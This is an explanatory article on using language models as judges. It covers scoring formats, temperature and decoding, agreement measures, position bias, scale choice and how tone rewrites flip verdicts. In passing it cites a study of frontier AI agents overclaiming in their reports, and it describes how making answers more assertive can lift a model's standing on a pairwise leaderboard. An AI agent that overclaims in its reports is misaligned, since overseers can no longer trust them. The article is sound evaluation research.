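# Single-answer, pairwise and fine-grained scoring by LLM judges, and how decoding affects their consistency

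## What a judge model does and how its reliability is measured

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that evaluates the output of another model or of a person. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, fill public leaderboards and train other models, mostly on tasks that have no answer key. A short program can grade a multiple-choice question by checking the letter. But thousands of different travel blog posts about Hawaii would be good, and a program that counts the words a post shares with a reference answer will fail to recognize most of them.

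People can grade such text, and their preferences remain the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their human graders, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected more than 50,000 verdicts from five recent judges for about $157. (A verdict here means whatever the judge finally outputs: a score, a winner, a tie, or a yes or no.)

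Zheng and colleagues introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, and the usual division into formats. They also introduced two test beds that much of the later research relies on. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, math and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the response they prefer.

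### One question, judged three ways

For example, in a shopping problem from Zheng and colleagues, Benjamin buys five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, and the task is to find the total price. Response A gives $115 and response B gives $295. Both are wrong, because the correct total is $280.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question with both responses and must name the better one or declare a tie. In one example, GPT-4 as judge worked out the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295 and declared B the winner. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to solve the problem itself, it correctly reached $280. The wrong answer in the prompt had apparently led it to make the addition error.

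In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a number, in this case from 1 to 10 after a short explanation. Responses A and B go to the judge in separate calls, and whoever runs the evaluation compares the two numbers afterwards. A sound judge would give both a low score. The prompt doesn't specify whether $295 deserves an extra point for being closer.

In fine-grained scoring, the judge applies stated criteria instead of forming an overall impression. A checklist for Benjamin's books might cover whether the total is $280, whether the response shows its working and whether it gives an amount in dollars. Both responses would fail the first two checks and pass the third. The other common variant is a rubric, which describes what each level of the scale means. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used a rubric that names five criteria, including correctness,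 clarity and instruction following, and gives a reference point for each band of a scale from 0 to 100.

Zheng and colleagues originally listed three formats, which were pairwise comparison, single-answer grading and reference-guided grading. The third adds a correct solution to the prompt and can be combined with either of the others. In 20 judgments of math answers, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem first, and 3 times when given a solution it had produced separately. Their overall scores combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. They suggested separating these in future work, as fine-grained scoring does.

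Their best-known result concerns GPT-4, which is now several generations old. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the votes of human experts 85% of the time, while two experts matched each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude every case in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its pick when the two responses swapped places, a symptom of position bias. With these cases included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% between two experts, where random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 still agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did, but neither rate is very high.

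### From probabilities to a verdict

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Where the verdict belongs, the options that matter are a few tokens such as A, B and whatever stands for a tie. Their probabilities form the verdict distribution. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it like this, with a_i for the logit of option i and T for the temperature:

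`p(i) = exp(a_i/T) / sum_j exp(a_j/T)`

Suppose the logits for a single verdict token are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for a tie. At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 87%, 12% and 2%, and at T = 2 they flatten to 51%, 31% and 19%. A stays the most likely verdict because temperature divides all the logits by the same positive number, which changes the spread of the probabilities but not their order.

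The decoding method then selects a token using these probabilities. Sampling draws one at random, weighted by probability, so at T = 1 the judge in the example would name A about two times in three. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would name A every time. The formula is undefined at T = 0, and software generally uses greedy decoding at that setting. An evaluator can also read the probabilities directly if the provider reveals them. Many current judges offer less control. Han and Kim could not set a temperature for three of their five judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna).

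Most judge prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict, so the probability of each verdict depends on the explanation the judge has just written. One different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different winner. The rule about order still holds for the final token, given the text before it, but not for the judgment as a whole. For example, a judge might have three possible openings, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, where the first always ends in a verdict for A and the other two always end in B. Sampling at T = 1 gives B 60% of the time, but greedy decoding gives A every time because it always follows the first opening.

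### The measures

The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of items on which two verdicts are the same. A judge that picks the human voter's favorite in 85 of 100 comparisons has a match rate of 85%. But some matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the number of options and how unevenly the raters use them. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each assign label A to 95% of items and label B to the rest. They would match on 90.5% of items by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so a match rate of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

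Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two raters above, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. On ordered scales, alpha can also treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's analysis of MT-Bench, the human match rate was 82.7%, but alpha among the same people was only 0.478. The judge Qwen3-32B matched people 71.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.426. Many papers instead report Cohen's kappa, which applies the same kind of correction to two raters.

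The flip rate measures how much one judge's verdicts vary across identical requests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as 1 minus the share of the most common verdict. If 50 identical requests return A 43 times, B 5 times and a tie twice, the flip rate is 14%. Recent judges can have much lower flip rates on suitable tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sorted AI agents' reports from 774 runs into three categories, eight times per run, with an average flip rate of 2.3%.

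For numerical scores, reliability can be measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than from rerunning the judge. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single run, so about a quarter of the variation was noise, and 0.937 for the average of five runs. Because the measure is a ratio, the same variation between runs would have given a lower figure if the 20 solutions had been closer in quality.

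Rank correlation compares two orderings, usually a judge's ranking of models and a human ranking. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a judge that reverses two pairs has a tau of (34 − 2)/36, or 0.89. Spearman's rho uses each model's position in the two rankings and is interpreted in much the same way.

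Ordinary correlation can overstate how closely a judge agrees with people because it ignores a constant offset. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than people do correlates perfectly with them, even though its scores never match theirs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those also passed a second test, which used Cohen's kappa with agreement between people as the benchmark.

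When the judge itself is random, each of these figures is the result of only one draw. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three small judges (Llama 3 8B, Starling 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B) pick the best response to reasoning questions at a temperature of 0.25. They did this 100 times, changing only the random seed, and computed how far the three judges agreed in each run. Agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.000. Half of the runs fell between 0.395 and 0.469, so the extremes were unusual, but a researcher who ran the test once could not have known whether their result was one of them.

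Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero hides a judge's inconsistency without removing it. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the result "fixed randomness". Their reliability coefficient was 1 for every judge at temperature zero and between 0.42 and 0.80 at higher temperatures. With greedy decoding, a judge gives the same verdict every time, whether its verdict distribution is 51% to 49% or 99% to 1%.

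### Repeating, agreeing and ordering

Reliability can mean that a judge gives the same verdict when it repeats a judgment, that it agrees with people, or that it ranks models in the right order, which in practice nearly always means the order that human votes give. It helps to keep these meanings separate. A judge that scores everything 7 is perfectly consistent, with a flip rate of zero, but it agrees with people only where they also give a 7, and it cannot rank models because they all tie.

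A judge model can repeat its own scores consistently while agreeing poorly with people. Tiwari had two small open models score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Disagreement among the nine human annotators cannot explain these low correlations, because the annotators correlated with one another at 0.967. LLaMA-3-8B also scored responses higher than the annotators did, by an average of 23 points out of 100. Both models are weak judges by current standards, and the responses came from a very small model, so the numbers may not carry over to stronger judges.

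A judge's ranking of models can also stay stable while its individual verdicts change. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge ten times at temperature zero on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Individual verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time, but the set of top models was the same in all ten runs at every cutoff. This stable order is not necessarily correct, because two Claude Sonnet judges reversed between 18% and 29% of the model pairs.

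Han and Kim measured all three properties on the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, in each of which a user had voted for one side. They gave each judge every pair in both orders and counted conflicting answers as a tie. For 500 of these comparisons, they ran the whole procedure three times.

| Judge | Same verdict all three times | Agreement with human votes (kappa) | Order of nine models (tau) |
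|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2% | 0.266 | 0.889 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.8% | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.5% | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.7% | 0.052 | 0.167 |

Agreement on single comparisons is low for every judge, partly because of the design. The judges could call a tie and the voters in this sample had not, so every tie counts as a miss. Each human label is also just one person's vote. Even so, the best two judges reversed only 2 of the 36 pairs of models. Mistakes on single items tend to cancel out in a ranking if they affect all models equally. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reported that several older judges also agreed poorly with people on individual answers but ranked nine models much as people did.

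Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not cancel errors that lean in one direction. GPT-6 Luna repeated its verdicts nearly as often as Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it reversed 15 pairs, compared with Sonnet's 6. It favored Anthropic's models by about 0.25 more than the voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. This preference may not be a fixed trait of Luna, because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning switched off and could not tell how much that setting affected the result.

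## Scoring one response alone

A prompt for single-answer scoring contains the user's question, the response, the qualities to be judged and a scale. An evaluator can also add a correct or exemplary answer as a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical prompt without a reference answer. The prompt lists qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety, and describes what each score means in a sentence or two. The judge then writes feedback followed by a whole number, which a short program extracts.

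The judge model gives each possible score a probability, for example 55% for an 8, 30% for a 7 and 15% for a 9. The decoding method picks one score from this distribution, and the evaluator usually sees only that score.

To compare two models, the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. If model A gets 8 and model B gets 7, A wins by one point, and equal scores make a tie. Over a whole benchmark, the evaluator subtracts the models' average scores. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to both turns of the 80 MT-Bench questions on a 10-point scale. GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94 and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, averaged 6.39, a gap of 1.55 points.

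### Cost and independence from rivals

Scoring each response alone takes one judge call per response, so the number of calls grows linearly with the number of models. Nine models answering 80 single-turn questions need 720 calls, while comparing every pair of models in both orders would take 5,760. Adding a tenth model takes 80 more calls with single-answer scoring and 1,440 more with pairwise comparison.

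The other advantage is that a response's score doesn't depend on which other response the evaluator chooses to compare it with. The judge can't favor a response for being shown first or second, and a decent response can't look poor just because it was paired with an excellent one. Old scores also remain usable when a new model is released, as long as the judge and the prompt stay the same.

Zheng and colleagues warned that changing the judge would probably shift absolute scores more than pairwise results. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on grading research-level mathematics, found that GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much of a scale from 1 to 10, while the scores of two Qwen3 models clustered near 10. An 8 would therefore be a good score from the GPT-OSS models but a poor one from the Qwen3 models. Changing the prompt had less effect. It shifted the general level of the GPT-OSS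 scores, but the rankings of the solutions under different prompts still correlated above 0.9, with each score averaged over 64 calls.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 was only slightly less accurate when it scored responses separately than when it compared them in pairs. On the first turn, when both GPT-4 and the human expert had a preference, they agreed 85% of the time with either method. With ties included, agreement fell to 60% for single-answer scoring and 66% for pairwise comparison. GPT-4 produced more ties when it scored the responses separately.

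### Why scores crowd together

These ties come from the format's main weakness, which is that the prompt doesn't show the judge how a 6 differs from an 8. The judge scores each response without seeing any others, so it can't compare several before settling on a standard, as a teacher can with a stack of essays. Most responses from a modern chatbot are fluent and relevant, so they look good in isolation and the judge gives them high marks.

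Girrbach and colleagues tested 12 open models as judges, three of them trained specifically for judging. They took 5,000 prompts from a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and used GPT-4's preferences as the standard. Each judge scored every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, on a 1-5 scale and on a 1-10 scale.

The scores were unstable. For the steadiest judges, including Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, 70% to 80% of the scores matched the most common score for the same response, a flip rate of 20% to 30%. For Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B, only 40% to 50% matched, a flip rate of 50% to 60%. This measure is strict, since a 7 in place of an 8 counts as a miss just as a 2 does. But a one-point difference matters when good and bad responses score so close together. On the 1-10 scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, while Qwen2.5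 70B and Selene 70B gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

Describing each score level did not prevent the crowding, although every prompt in this experiment did so. (The ten-point prompt, as printed, also asks for "an integer between 1 and 5" above a list of ten levels. If the judges received it in that form, it may have added some noise, though averages above 8 suggest that they mostly followed the list.)

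Girrbach and colleagues counted how often the preferred response scored strictly higher than the other, and how often it scored at least as high. The difference is the share of ties. The last column counts half of the ties as correct, which is the average result of breaking them at random.

| Judge and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher | Correct after coin tosses |
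|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B, 1-5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama3 70B, 1-10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, 1-5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, 1-10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% | 63.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1-5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1-10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

The longer scale roughly halved the ties for InternLM2.5, but the extra verdicts were wrong as often as right, so the judge stayed close to chance. Llama3 70B benefited more, gaining about two and a half times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. A finer scale therefore reduces ties for any judge, but it adds information only if the judge can tell the responses apart.

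A stronger judge and a much longer scale do not necessarily solve the problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, at temperature zero. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and about 67% of the pairs tied. Many of the responses were probably similar because they all came from Llama models, but the reference labels supplied with the data tied only 16% of the pairs. For 99% of the prompts, at least two responses shared the top score. Picking the top-scoring response, with ties broken at random, improved on a random pick by only 21% as much as a perfect choice would have.

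Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs side by side, and ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the scores had tied but the reference labels differed, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. This suggests that, at least in this case, much of the information was lost when GPT-5 turned its judgments into scores.

An ordinary correlation can hide this loss. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and a judge whose scores reflect this can correlate fairly well with the labels without being much help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. About 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. A later judge, GPT-5.2, did much better on a sample of 500 prompts, reaching a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieving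 69% of the possible improvement.

Ties are less of a problem when comparing whole models, and Landesberg accepts that overall measures can be suitable there. Suppose models A and B tie on 335 of 500 prompts, and A scores one point higher on 100 of the others and one point lower on 65. The average difference is only 0.07 points, but this is nearly three standard errors from zero, so the 165 untied prompts are enough to show which model the judge prefers.

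### Choosing a scale

Evaluators commonly use scales of 1-5, 1-10 or 0-100 and treat them as interchangeable after converting the scores to a common range. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the scale affects how closely LLM judges agree with people. They drew 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students scored every item on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100, with about a week or more between sessions on the same material. Six LLM judges scored the same items on the same scales at a temperature of 1: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B.

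For each item, the researchers compared the average human score with the average judge score, using a form of the intraclass correlation that also penalizes a constant offset between the two.

| Items | 0-5 | 0-10 | 0-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
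| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-5 scale came first overall and on four of the six benchmarks. It also had the smallest average distance between human and judge scores, at 11.1% of the range, compared with 12.2% for 0-10 and 11.5% for 0-100. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, 0-5 came first or tied for first in six of the eight cases, and 0-10 did so in none.

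This pattern is real but small. With 25 items per benchmark, some of the differences in the lower rows could easily be due to chance. The 0-10 scale did best on MT-Bench, the closest of the six benchmarks to ordinary chatbot evaluation. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0-5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.816 and Mistral's was 0.596, while changing the scale never changed any single judge's agreement by more than 0.072. Because the students changed scales along with the judges, we can't tell from the result whose scoring shifted.

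Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *TrustJudge* that a 5-point scale discards information, because two responses of different quality can both receive a 4. They measured how often a judge's separate scores for two responses conflicted with its verdict when it compared them directly. Moving from a 5-point to a 100-point scale reduced the conflict rate from 28.0% to 24.0% for GPT-4o and from 29.7% to 24.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

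These two results measure different things, so they need not conflict. Wang and colleagues measured whether a judge's scores fit its own comparisons, which doesn't directly measure agreement with people. Their measure also counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the judge picks a winner in the direct comparison. A longer scale would reduce such conflicts even if the extra digits were random, since a random tie-break agrees with the direct verdict half the time. Li and colleagues measured agreement with people, but they allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 4.35 out of 5 instead of 87 out of 100. Their experiment therefore tested the effect of the scale's endpoints and is not evidence for limiting a judge to six whole numbers.

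*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the end numbers of a scoring range matter even if a judge can convert between ranges. GPT-5-mini scored its own answers to six benchmarks on 13 ranges, some deliberately odd, with nothing else changed. On 0-5, it gave the top mark 78.9% of the time, which isn't necessarily generous, because many of the answers were correct solutions to math problems. But on a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 most often, 58.5% of the time. A 7.0 on that range converts to only 80 on a 100-point range. The judge seems to have given 7.0 because it is a familiar round number, even though the maximum was 7.2.

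Scores also vary between common scales, though less than they do with unusual ones. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini gave the same answers an average of 97.4 out of 100 when it used a 0-5 scale, and 93.3 when it used either 0-10 or 0-100. If different teams had each scored one model on different scales, that four-point gap could pass for a difference between the models. The effect was usually smaller for stronger judges. Between 0-5 and 0.74-1.48, a range nobody would choose in practice, the converted score moved by more than 10 points in 12.7% of cases for GPT-5.4 and in 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

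When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent response, the share of math scores on the 6.2-7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from their 0-5 equivalents fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, presumably because excellence is much harder to define for such prompts.

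A 0-5 scale with decimals seems a reasonable default when the goal is agreement with people. A scale of five whole numbers separates similar responses poorly. A 100-point scale offers more room, but a judge may not use it, as GPT-5 gave only 20 distinct values, so it helps to count distinct scores and ties in a trial run.

### What a reference answer adds

With a reference answer, the judge mainly has to compare answers rather than solve the problem while grading. This probably explains why a separately produced solution helped GPT-4 so much in grading the math answers that Zheng and colleagues tested.

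Comparing a response with a reference answer is still not trivial. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a student's solution to a math problem against a reference answer. The judge must check the logic, notice missing steps and decide how much partial credit an incomplete argument deserves, so a matching final number is not enough to determine the score. The reference may also be wrong, particularly if the judge model wrote it.

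References help less when many different answers would be good. One excellent blog post about Hawaii gives the judge a standard of quality, but no way to decide how many points to deduct from a post about a different island. Li and colleagues attribute the weak agreement on summaries, truthfulness and chatbot answers partly to missing context or reference information. That is plausible for the truthfulness questions but explains less about the summaries, since the judges had the full source text and agreement still didn't exceed 0.582.

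### When only a score will do

Some decisions involve only one response. A teacher needs to know whether a solution passes, and a company needs to know whether a drafted reply is good enough to send. Choosing the better of two replies doesn't help if both are bad. *RealMath-Eval* identifies grading, educational feedback and reward modeling (using scores to train another model) as uses that need a meaningful absolute score. For such uses, the evaluator has to accept some noise in the scores and control it as well as possible.

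Errors that leave a ranking unchanged can still affect which responses meet a fixed pass mark. Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B judge scored responses an average of 23 points higher than people did. If that difference were the same for every response, the ranking would not change, but a pass mark of 70 would admit responses that people scored at 47. Random variation matters most for responses near the pass mark. If a judge gives a response an 8 in seven runs out of ten and a 7 in the other three, a pass mark of 8 will reject it 30% of the time.

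An evaluator should use human decisions to set the pass mark instead of choosing a number that sounds high. People pass or fail a sample of responses, the judge scores the same sample, and the evaluator checks which responses each possible cut-off would admit. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding method and threshold. A check of one combination does not carry over to another, so a new cut-off needs its own check even if the judge generally agrees well with people.

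For example, suppose people would pass 50 out of 100 replies. With a pass mark of 8, the judge passes 60 replies, including 48 of the good ones, so 20% of those it passes are bad. With a pass mark of 9, it passes 30, including 28 good ones, so only 7% are bad, but it rejects 22 of the 50 good replies. The company might prefer something in between, but if the judge only gives whole numbers, there is no cut-off between 8 and 9.

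## Comparing two responses directly

A pairwise judge chooses between two responses, usually labeled A and B, so it doesn't need a scale. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses about the shortest prompt possible. The judge sees a text and two summaries of it, and outputs A, B, or C for a tie. Longer prompts add a criterion, a request for an explanation and an instruction to ignore the order and length of the responses.

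The warnings don't work well enough, so careful evaluators ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the two responses the second time. The labels A and B refer to positions in the prompt, so an "A" in the second call is a vote for the response that was B in the first. The evaluator has to translate it back before combining the verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a strict rule for combining the verdicts from the two orders. A response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders; otherwise the result is a tie. In a win rate, a tie usually counts as half a win for each side. Averaging the two verdicts gives the same result when the judge picks A once and B once. But if it picks A once and calls a tie once, the strict rule gives a tie, while averaging gives A three quarters of a win. Calling the judge only once per comparison, in a random order, halves the number of calls. Single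 verdicts may still depend on the order, but over thousands of comparisons each model comes first about equally often, so neither gets an overall advantage.

*JudgeLM* (2023), a paper on training models to be judges, criticizes the strict rule as a compromise that doubles the number of calls without making the judge more reliable. This is fair, since the second call only detects that the verdict depends on the order of the responses. *JudgeLM* instead swaps the responses in the training data, so that the judge learns to attend to their content. But most evaluators use a judge they can't retrain, and for them a tie is better than a win that depends on the order.

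### What the judge can see side by side

Suppose two summaries of a news article are both clear and accurate, but one leaves out the date of the election it describes. Scored separately, each might get an 8, because nothing in the prompt draws attention to the missing date. The omission is much easier to notice when the judge reads the summaries together. The judge also only has to decide which summary is better, without working out how many points to deduct for a missing date. If it is stricter than usual on a particular run, that affects both summaries.

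This is probably why GPT-5 could often pick the better response in Landesberg's experiment even when it had given both the same score. Large differences are still easier to judge than small ones. When Zheng and colleagues grouped their results by pair of models, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched pairs and nearly 100% of the time on the most uneven ones.

A direct comparison also makes irrelevant differences easier to detect. If one summary sounds more confident or is twice as long, the judge will detect that as readily as the missing date.

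### How position bias can hide a preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers, which were usually about equally good. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the names given to the assistants. When the researchers changed the names, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned toward the second answer instead. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive, and the researchers weren't sure whether the samples had introduced new biases.

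A simple model shows how position bias can hide a judge's real preference. Suppose the judge outputs only the letter A or B. The log-odds of A are the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B), so 0 means an even chance. Let d be how strongly the judge favors response A for its content, and b how strongly it favors whichever response comes first.

`A shown first:   log-odds of A = d + b`

`A shown second:  log-odds of A = d - b`

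With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the log-odds of the judge choosing A are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.38. If the evaluator samples one verdict in each order, A wins both in 31% of trials (0.82 × 0.38), B wins both in 11%, and the verdicts split in 58%.

With greedy decoding, the judge picks A in the first call and B in the second every time the evaluator repeats the test. The result is always a tie, which hides the judge's preference for A.

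The sampled verdicts do reveal the preference. A wins in both orders about 2.7 times as often as B does. This ratio is e^(2d), which doesn't depend on b because the position bias helps A in one order and hurts it equally in the other. With b = 2, the two verdicts would disagree in 77% of trials, but A would still win 2.7 times as often as B in the rest. An evaluator who can read the probabilities doesn't need to sample, since half the sum of A's log-odds in the two orders is d and half their difference is b.

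Zhang and colleagues use the same model, with a tie option added, and show that judging a pair in only one order cannot separate quality from position. Log-odds of 1.5 in one call could come from a judge that clearly prefers A and has no position bias (d = 1.5, b = 0), or from one that slightly prefers B but strongly favors the first response (d = −0.5, b = 2).

Greedy decoding detects a preference if d is larger than b. The difference in quality varies from prompt to prompt, so over a benchmark a greedy judge would detect the large differences and score the small ones as ties. Two models could then look equal even if one were slightly better on almost every prompt.

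Recent judges still have position bias, but several favor the second response. Zhang and colleagues ran three judges on pairs of summaries at temperature zero and counted the cases where swapping the order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 cases, 273 favoring the second summary and 27 the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much steadier, with 142 cases, 68 favoring the second and 38 the first.

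*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 was the only one of its eight judges without a clear order effect in either test condition. Most of the others leaned toward the version labeled B, while Llama-4-Maverick leaned toward A. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a new judge on the assumption that it favors the first response.

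### Ties and forced choices

Some prompts leave out the tie option and force the judge to choose, which loses information that the evaluator can't recover later. Suppose a judge picks A in 60 of 100 forced comparisons. It may have had a real preference in every case. Or it may have preferred A in 30 and B in 20, found the other 50 pairs equally good, and split those in the same 3:2 ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices look the same in both situations. Swapping the order of the responses helps only partly. If the judge's choice changes, the responses may be equal, or position bias may have overridden a real difference.

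A judge may also fail to call a tie when it should. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested always called a tie when the two answers were identical. Ties are harder to recognize when the answers are equally good but worded differently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used such answers to compare the pairwise and pointwise formats.

In one experiment, 400 prompts each combined a question with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering tone. Both versions still followed every instruction, so a judge asked only about formatting should have called them equal.

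Four open models served as judges. For pairwise comparison, the researchers ran each pair in both orders and combined the logits for A, B and tie. For single-answer scoring, the judge gave each response a score from 1 to 7, and equal scores counted as a tie. Pairwise comparison produced ties in 2% to 7% of cases, compared with 85% to 93% for single-answer scoring.

### When a change of tone changes the winner

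In their second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used existing MT-Bench answers, which have no formatting rules to check. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. Then o3-mini rewrote the losing answer in one of the three tones, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. They counted a reversal if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

| Judge | Pairwise preferences reversed | Single-answer preferences reversed | Pairwise ties on equal responses | Single-answer ties on equal responses |
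|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, the new tone reversed about 35% of the pairwise preferences and 9% of the preferences based on scores. The three tones had almost the same effect (35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for wordiness and 34.9% for flattery). The larger judges were no more resistant overall than the smaller ones.

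A third experiment reused the formatting prompts to compare a response that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or three. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B could generally identify the better response, whether they compared the two directly or scored each one separately, especially when the worse response broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, mainly for responses that broke one or two instructions. Accuracy with single-answer scores stayed about the same.

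The researchers also tested whether a developer could use this weakness to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench models in both formats and made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose considerably in the pairwise ranking, while the ranking based on separate scores changed less.

### Is single-answer scoring really more robust?

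Tripathi and colleagues conclude that single-answer scoring is more robust and recommend it for tasks such as instruction following. But a judge that gives every response a 7 would look ideal in the first two experiments, since all its pairs would tie. A low number of reversals could therefore mean either that the judge ignores tone or that its scores are too coarse to register most changes of any kind.

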